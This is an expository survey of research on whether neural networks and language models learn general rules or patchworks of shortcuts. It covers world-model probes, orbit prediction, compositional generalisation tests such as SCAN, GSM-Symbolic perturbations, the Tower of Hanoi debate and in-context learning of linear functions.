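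On this account, the network has a good map but loses track of its position. Its patterns of activity for different intersections overlap. When a long journey still has far to go, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and signals for other positions interfere with it. Many of the resulting mistakes do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%.

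This is convincing evidence that the drawn map misrepresented what the random-walk network had learned. The network is still unreliable, since more than a quarter of the detoured journeys failed even with outside help. The test also supports the original conclusion about the networks trained on shortest routes and on slightly varied ones, where it located only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively. Those networks did encode compass directions, but heading roughly towards the destination is a shortcut that works only when nothing blocks the way.

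### Orbits without forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that acts between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and weakens with the square of the distance $r$ between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for unseen solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it further to output forces instead of positions. A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples for this.

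The researchers ran an automated search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. When they replaced the network with a simple predictor that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time. The search can therefore find the law in a system that extrapolates from those quantities.

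A planet's path around a much heavier star doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, so the orbit alone doesn't determine the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two of the true forces from each test orbit in the extra training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a formula unlike Newton's.

The researchers also ran a much smaller test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Because the models had been trained on plenty of physics, this is better evidence that they failed to recognise where a rule applied than that they had never learned it. All three are now well behind the best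 models.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*, blaming some of its design choices for the result. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to show which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used numbers instead and added noise during training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

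With 100 past positions, a simple probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, the forces were almost perfect (about 0.999) and the ellipse was worse (about 0.9). The physics explains why two positions have this effect. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_t + (\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}) + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

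where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration. A network that sees the last two positions already has everything here except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

Both networks found a compact rule, one the ellipse and the other Newton's law. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions because noise disturbs it less. Newton's law is more valuable because it also covers cases such as a spacecraft firing its engine, where the ellipse is useless. But Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's law by imposing a limit that they knew suited Newtonian physics. They also didn't repeat the test of retraining the network to output forces, and they only speculate that their Newtonian network would do better on unfamiliar cases.

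Vafa and colleagues (2025) also question the Othello results. When they retrained a network to write out the board, its board often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. They conclude that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. However, in the same paper, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6% right on a new task, saying which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The first network had evidently learned something about the board that it could reuse.

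### Arithmetic by shortcuts

Language models learn arithmetic as a tiny part of a much larger task, and the mechanisms researchers find inside them look more like a collection of shortcuts than a general rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron favours results between 4 and 6. The neurons' combined outputs can pick out an answer, though no single neuron computes the sum.

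Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing works on an approximate copy of the network and follows one prompt at a time, so it can explain a particular answer but can't establish how the model adds in general.

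If the language model's estimate is off by less than 5, the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer exactly. The rotation method similarly combines partial evidence from its five dials. It counts as a rule because the five together give the right answer for every pair, which nobody has shown for the language model's shortcuts.

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that gradient descent normally produces patchworks, which they call fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network learns the same idea several times in unconnected places, and entangled when things that should be independent interfere with each other.

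Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some were bred on Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Others were trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. The pictures were practically identical, but changing one weight in a bred network might open the skull's mouth and leave the face symmetrical, while in a trained network it tended to distort the picture haphazardly.

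The experiment shows that two networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. This is weak evidence about large models, because a network that learns a single picture gains little from reusing anything. The Manhattan network is a more realistic example of entanglement. Its overlapping patterns cause measurable errors, but it still has a good map.

### What decides the outcome

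Training data made the biggest difference in the taxi experiments. Of two networks with 1.5 billion weights each, one learned from random walks and the other from slightly varied shortest routes. Researchers could reliably locate 99.6% of intersections in the first network and 17% in the second. Any legal turn can come next in a random walk, so the network has to track its location to predict well. On an efficient route, it can make a good guess at the next turn from the direction of the destination.

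Othello fits this pattern. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately. Neither comparison separates variety from quantity, because the random data set was also larger in each: 91 million random walks against 31 million varied shortest routes, and 20 million random Othello games against about 112,000 championship games.

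Size mattered less, and a smaller network sometimes did better. Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on the random walks, and it succeeded on 78% of detours, compared with 63% for the large one. Training the narrow network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn also raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82% to 95%.

Longer training can replace a patchwork of shortcuts with something closer to the underlying rule. The taxi network learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay before it could tell individual intersections apart. If its training had stopped then, or if the clock network's training had stopped before it generalised, the evidence would have favoured the view that networks learn shortcuts.

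The researchers in these experiments knew which rule they were looking for and could adjust the data, the objective or the design until a network learned it, which developers of a language model can rarely do.

### When a patchwork is enough

For cases close to the training data, a dense enough patchwork works as well as the rule. The shortest-route network found excellent routes between pairs of places it had never seen together, even though its internal map of the city was poor. Someone who never needed a detour would not have noticed the flaw.

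How well a patchwork of heuristics generalises depends on what its pieces cover. If each piece covers a whole case, as in a lookup table, the number of pieces has to grow with the number of cases. Pieces that cover parts of a case can be combined to handle many more cases. A child who adds long numbers on paper uses 100 memorised sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying. This patchwork gives the right answer for numbers of any length because the procedure combines the sums correctly. Finding many small heuristics in a network therefore doesn't show that it can't generalise. Researchers also need to know whether the heuristics still combine correctly in unfamiliar cases.

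A patchwork that covers every current case can still be hard to update when the world changes. If a city closes a street, a route planner with a map can delete that street and recalculate. A system that has learned good routes separately has to correct every route that used the street, and it may need new examples for many of them. If general intelligence means learning quickly, this is a serious weakness, even in a system that made no mistakes before the closure.

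## Whether models cope with new combinations and altered problems

Researchers test whether a network's heuristics still combine correctly in unfamiliar cases by giving it new combinations of familiar parts and altered versions of familiar problems. These tests are informative only if the cases are new to the network, which depends on what "new" means.

### What counts as outside

Chollet argues in his textbook that a trained network can only interpolate between its training examples. In the exact geometric sense, interpolation means making a prediction about a point inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolation means making one about a point outside it. If the examples are pins in a board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. The definition also works in more dimensions. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example,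 is one point in a space of 784 dimensions.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that networks almost never interpolate by this definition. Suppose the mango shopper measures 1,000 mangoes in 1,000 unrelated ways. The next mango has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low on any one measure, and a single record puts it outside the hull. The chance that it sets no records is about 13.5%.

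For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. When they looked at 30 of the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent a photograph, only 1% of the test photographs from a large public collection fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when test and training examples come from the same distribution.

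So the claim that networks only interpolate is false in the geometric sense of "interpolate". This doesn't show that networks generalise far beyond their data, because the hull is a poor measure of novelty. On a clock face with 97 marks, every mark lies outside the hull of the other 96, although it sits right between two neighbours. Conversely, if a network has trained only on sums of even numbers up to 96, the sum 3 + 5 lies inside the hull, although the training data contains no odd numbers.

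A better way to test whether a network merely interpolates is to examine where it makes errors. Researchers can choose a measure of difference beforehand, then take cases that one rule covers equally well and rank them by how much they differ from anything in the training data. A network that merely interpolates performs worse as the difference grows, while one that has learned the rule performs equally well throughout.

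Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, describe each problem by the parts it needs, and compare the combinations that occur in training with all the combinations those parts could form. This gives a natural boundary for the training distribution when problems are made of parts. If a network has seen problems that need one part and problems that need another, but never a problem that needs both, then a problem that needs both is outside the training distribution, although each part is familiar. A problem that needs a part the network has never seen is further outside.

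Researchers have to know both the parts and the training data to draw this boundary, and they usually know both only in artificial tasks they design themselves.

### "John loves Mary"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made new combinations central to this debate in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English only by memorising a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but real speakers know both.

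Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts have parts. If the mind builds "John loves Mary" from separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, it already has everything it needs for "Mary loves John". A neural network could instead have one unit for the whole first thought and nothing for the second. They accepted that a network could be built to handle both, but objected that one could just as easily be built to handle only one, so being a network does not explain why minds are systematic.

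This argument concerns explanation and doesn't predict how a particular network will perform. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned it into an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands in simple English, which the network has to translate into series of actions. For example, "jump twice and turn left" should become JUMP JUMP LTURN.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for such tasks, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, along with thousands of longer commands that used other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The best network then got 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean has no trouble understanding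 "jump twice".

The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90%. The likely reason is that the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. The best score on commands that needed more actions than any in training was about 21%.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni obtained a very different result with a small transformer. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained it on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented grammar. In one grammar, "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. If "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" must mean three yellow circles. Because the grammar changes from puzzle to puzzle, as the bias did in the coin-flip experiments, the network has to work out the meanings from the examples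 it is given and then combine them.

On a grammar that was new to both, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, partly because its training included such mistakes. With similar training on SCAN, it handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly.

The result shows that a standard network can be systematic without built-in symbols. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the ability came from training that Lake and Baroni had designed to produce it. Each test grammar was new, but it used the same kinds of rules as the training grammars. When a test required longer outputs than any in training, the network failed every time.

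### Two operations and four combinations

Writing out their reasoning ought to help language models with new combinations, because each step is then familiar. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using models they trained from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the training data.

Their main experiments used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, which allows four possible sequences, and the training examples showed the intermediate step. The models trained on three of the sequences and then had to perform the fourth, which applied the second operation twice.

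The models got the whole solution right every time on familiar sequences, but only 0.01% of the time on the new one. Their written steps followed the right path, but the final answers were wrong. In another test, models that had learned to replace the letters and then move them had to work in the opposite order. They always gave the right answer but never the right steps. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could reach the right answer by repeating the procedure they knew.

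Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the strings. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. They conclude that written reasoning is largely a "mirage" that works only on problems that resemble the training data.

By the error-based definition, these models were interpolating, but the experiment did little to encourage anything else. A network trained on three sequences can store three procedures more easily than it can learn that operations combine freely. The network in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment, by contrast, was trained on 100,000 grammars. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, but the larger models' training data was no more varied. They also found that the models quickly learned to handle new cases when these made up only 0.015%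 of some extra training data. The models probably needed so few examples because they had already learned something they could reuse.

They saw similar trends after fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their tasks. This is better evidence about real language models, although narrow fine-tuning may also limit a model to the combinations in the fine-tuning data.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. If $\Delta$ is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much the training and test distributions differ, and no single loss is larger than $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

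$$\text{test risk} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The theorem doesn't show that performance must fall outside the training distribution. It gives only an upper limit, and when the two distributions don't overlap, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is more than the largest possible loss. A rule that is right everywhere satisfies it, and so does a lookup table that fails on every new case. The limit also has no term for the complexity of what the network has learned, unlike the one from Goldblum and colleagues, so strictly it holds only for a function that somebody chose before seeing the data.

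### Learning to combine by trial and error

Reinforcement learning gives better results. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another function removes vowels, and applying it next gives "ths". The model first learned each function alone, without seeing the definitions during training, so it had to remember what each name meant.

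Next, the researchers trained three copies of the model. One practised single functions by reinforcement learning. Another practised pairs of functions by reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The third practised the same pairs by imitating its own correct solutions. The test used functions that the model had learned singly but had never combined in this stage. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

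| Training in the second stage | Two functions in a row | Three functions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions, reinforcement learning | under 25 | near 0 |
| Pairs, imitation of correct solutions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Pairs, reinforcement learning | 64 | 27 |

The test on pairs resembles the "jump" test in SCAN, since the model knew each function but had not practised combining it with others. The test on three functions goes further, because the second stage contained no chains of that length. With four functions, the model still got about 15% right. It also improved at Countdown, an unrelated puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). It scored 35% on puzzles with three numbers, compared with 17% for a model without the string training. The string-trained model had already learned the basics of Countdown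 but had not practised it by reinforcement learning. A model without those basics failed completely.

This complements Zhao and colleagues' result more than it contradicts it. Their models learned by imitating written solutions, and imitation failed for Yuan and colleagues too. In the reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training made the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas a model that only imitates its correct solutions never learns from its mistakes. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, similarly found that imitation made models rely too heavily on the most frequent combinations in the training data, and that reinforcement learning did better on several benchmarks.

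However, practising the parts separately isn't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on isolated mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but didn't reliably help models combine them. The training made no difference on problems that mixed greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using tasks about data structures, such as search trees. Kong and colleagues found that if they left a part out of the reinforcement learning, practising that part alone didn't make up for the omission, and the model had to practise combinations that used it.

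The gains extend beyond artificial strings to mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first supplies a number for the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78%, compared with 58% after training on single problems.

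Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. Some researchers doubt this, because the training might only increase how often a model gives right answers it could already produce occasionally. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving models with and without the training up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If the training had only made rare successes more common, the untrained model should have caught up as the number of attempts rose. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar in a small artificial world where they knew everything in the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, their model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

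Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reach a more sceptical conclusion, having found that reinforcement learning produced no new methods in a small model. They taught the model clock arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the start. Reinforcement learning on longer problems left the model at about 60% accuracy when it had learned only to work forwards, and it stayed at about 50% when it had learned only to work backwards. When it had learned both methods, it reached at least 95%, mainly by discovering which method suited which problem.

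These researchers disagree partly about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues count a reliable way of chaining known functions as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call it an improvement to an old one. Compositional generalisation requires only new combinations, so both sets of results are compatible with it.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that on chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training the model first on solved examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

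Even the successful models combine parts imperfectly. A model that got each function right 90% of the time, and made no mistakes in combining them, would get 73% of chains of three right, compared with the 27% in the table. This gap slightly overstates the errors in combining, because some functions lengthen the string and make the next step harder. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models learned to handle longer Countdown problems and new shapes of solution, but some shapes stayed difficult. The models did well when the work divided evenly, as in (3 + 7) × (8 − 6), and worse when each step sat inside the right-hand side of another, as in 3 × (7 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3))). Writing the second expression from left to right requires choosing the first 3 before working out what to multiply it by.

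### Changed numbers and small kiwis

The training data of finished language models is too vast to check for particular combinations, but researchers can alter a well-known problem and see whether the score falls. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 questions from a popular test of primary-school mathematics. They turned each question into a template and filled it with 50 different sets of names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. They then used these to test 25 models.

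Scores varied from version to version, by more than 12 percentage points for one model and by about 15 for another. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range, which suggested that some models had seen those questions in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns and did not reason, because the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much.

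Chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a pupil has an 80% chance of getting each question right, their scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The result for 21 of the 25 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same original questions. If the original numbers were slightly easier, nearly all the models would do better on them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which retests 20 open models, argues that many of the drops are statistically weak and partly reflect biases in the altered questions, though it also identifies some specific failures.

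Adding irrelevant information had a bigger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such additions lowered every model's score, by more than 65 percentage points in the worst case. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

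*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a 2026 rerun and attributes most of this drop to ambiguous questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant information, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones in the same style. On the full set, the drops were about as large as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each addition was irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. One rejected addition was that three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the number of points. On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is no more than chance would produce.

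The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so progress since then can't explain why GPT-4o did so much better on the approved questions. An AI system selected the questions that counted as fair, and it may have kept the ones that are easy for AI systems. But a second, more lenient checker kept 36% of the questions, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, a real drop of a few points would be hard to detect.

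Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every failure in the original study. The kiwi question was only about how many Oliver had, so the small ones still counted. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave some models eight solved examples in which the correct solution left out the irrelevant detail. This made the instructions fairly clear, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These small models probably did have trouble ignoring irrelevant information.

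Later models have much less trouble with such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. Only gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given distracting context.

Results on harder problems are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of change to problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as some small open models. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well, but distorted or unusually arranged text caused much more trouble, at least for the open models. Since Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing on the approved primary-school questions, its large drop here may reflect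 difficulty in reading strange formats more than difficulty with mathematics. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also lists olympiad-style problems on which leading models did worse after a change, but these examples don't show how often such failures happen.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* recounts that the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and that giving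 them the algorithm didn't help. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treats this as proof that even the latest models could not reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

Critics replied that the test was unfair because the models had to write out every move. The software engineer Willison noted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that large puzzles require more text than a model can produce. The table uses an estimate of about ten tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution for a solver who knows the algorithm and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

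| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 tokens, which was too few for a complete answer with 15 discs. But an answer for eight or ten discs would have fitted, and the models were already failing at those sizes, so output limits explain only part of the collapse.

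Occasional slips explain more of the fall, since the table shows that success drops steeply even for a solver who understands the puzzle perfectly but sometimes slips. They would also explain why supplying the algorithm made little difference. But the fall seems to have been steeper than slips alone would produce. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, summarised the Apple results as under 80% accuracy with seven discs and almost none with eight, whereas a constant rate of slips that gives 80% with seven discs gives 64% with eight. The models may have stopped trying to write out every move, which would fit their shorter reasoning.

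The paper also made a plain mistake with another puzzle, in which pairs of people had to cross a river under certain restrictions in a boat that held three. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, but the test counted every answer to those versions as a failure. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as its other author. Lawsen also reported that models did well on 15 discs when they could write a program that produces the moves.

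Dubach also reports an objection from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who argued that such puzzles test whether a model can follow an algorithm like a computer, more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics needs. This is a good reason not to treat the collapse as a general failure of reasoning. But following a known rule over many steps is also useful, and a model that can't do it is limited. How much this matters depends partly on whether the harness lets the model run programs.

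Models still had this limit in early 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that failures begin as the puzzles get larger. It points out that each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves where an error can occur. Newer models have since surpassed these two models.

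### Limits of the model and faults of the test

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and 75 after someone alters them. The difference is probably real, since scores on two sets of this size would rarely differ by more than about ten points by chance. A drop to 85 could easily be luck. Researchers can detect smaller differences by using more questions or by comparing the model's result on each question with its result on the altered version.

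Competent people should then answer the altered questions without seeing the official answers. If they disagree, the questions are ambiguous, and a model's "wrong" answers may be reasonable. For puzzles, a program can often search every possibility to check whether a solution exists. Such a search would have caught the impossible river crossings before any model attempted them.

If the questions are fair, the next step is to test whether the model can apply each function on its own. A model that can't apply a single function will fail on a chain of three, and that failure doesn't show how well it combines functions. Yuan and colleagues therefore sorted their models' wrong answers by type of error. Before the model was trained on pairs of functions, it mostly ignored one of the functions or misread how they were combined. After that training, most of its remaining mistakes came from getting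 a single function wrong.

Long tasks need a similar check. *LEAD* (2026) describes a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt includes the best strategy and the model has to write the position of the discs after every move. This shows whether the model chose a wrong move or recorded the result of a right one incorrectly. In another version, the model receives only the current position and makes one move at a time. A model that does well on this version but badly on the full puzzle can apply the strategy but fails to keep track of the discs.

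Results from later models also help show whether a failure was due to the model or the test. If a newer model does well on the same questions, they were answerable, and the older models' failures probably reflected real limits. If all models, even the strongest, score zero at the same point, the test itself may be broken.

A good score can also mislead. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model may solve the puzzle without combining anything in a new way. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the parts themselves. Yuan and colleagues used invented functions such as func_16, which couldn't have been in the model's earlier training data, so they knew where it had learned each function and which combinations it had been trained on.

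## Whether models learn unfamiliar structures from a few examples

Yuan and colleagues' model could combine invented functions, but only after it had learned each one in training. People often grasp a new rule from a few examples. The closest thing to this in current AI systems is in-context learning.

A model that answers correctly after a few examples may have worked out a new rule from the prompt, or the examples may have shown it which of its existing rules to use. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) calls the first "task learning" and the second "task retrieval". For example, if a prompt gives "maison → house" and "chat → cat", followed by "chien", a model that answers "dog" has learned from the prompt that the task is translation, but it already knew the French word.

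Ciphers better separate recognising a familiar task from learning a new one from examples. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet is a well-known cipher, so a model may recognise it. But there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to scramble the alphabet, and if the prompt uses a random one, the model has to work out the substitutions from the examples. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tests with ciphers and other tasks show that language models can combine the two strategies.

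To control what a model already knows, researchers have studied the question in small networks that they train from scratch on numerical problems.

### Linear functions in a prompt

The standard experiment comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). It uses linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. With two coefficients, if (1, 1) gives 5 and (1, −1) gives 1, the coefficients must be 3 and 2, so (2, 1) gives 8. Each example supplies one equation, so finding eight coefficients takes eight independent examples if the outputs contain no noise.

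The usual way to solve such problems is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. If many sets fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest coefficients. For random functions with eight coefficients, its average squared error after $k$ examples, as a share of the error from always answering zero, is

$$1 - \frac{k}{8} \quad \text{for } k \le 8$$

It halves the error after four examples and removes it after eight.

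Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 32 million prompts, each containing examples of a new random linear function with 20 coefficients, and then tested it on functions it had never seen. After 20 examples, the transformer had an error of 0.02, while least squares had an error of 0. After 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

Recall can't explain this result, because answering with the closest of the network's 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. Another network trained on only 10,000 functions did almost as well, although answering with the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

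But the network had not learned least squares exactly. When the inputs in the prompt were three times as large as in training, its error after 40 examples was 0.58, while least squares works at any scale. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found similar failures with polynomials, where networks that were nearly perfect on familiar distributions got much worse when the inputs or the functions changed. Naim attributes this to the transformer's last processing step, which limits how large an output can get, and to the network basing its answer on only a few of the examples.

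The same training can produce learners that beat standard methods. Garg and colleagues trained a network on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples of a new tree, the network's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees. When the researchers simplified the inputs to suit XGBoost, its error was still 0.31. But the network had an advantage because every tree in its training had the same shape and size as the new one. Under Chollet's formula, that knowledge would count as part of the network's priors.

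### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for a point at which more variety in the training tasks turns recall into learning. They used noisy linear functions with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per prompt. They trained each network only on its own fixed set of functions, with new inputs every time.

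They compared the networks with two ideal methods. One is pure recall. It assumes that the function in the prompt is one of the $M$ training functions, and averages their coefficients $\mathbf{w}_i$ according to how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)^2\Big)$$

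Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ and $y_j$ are the input and output of example $j$, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ is the variance of the noise. A function whose total squared error is 5 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times less weight. The other method, ridge regression, allows for every linear function. It works like least squares but favours small coefficients, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

With up to about 64 training functions, the networks behaved like the recall method and did badly on new functions. As the number rose, they behaved more like ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more training on the same functions made the networks rely more on recall, while above it, such training made them better at functions they had never seen. Adding data without adding variety can therefore make a network worse at learning new tasks.

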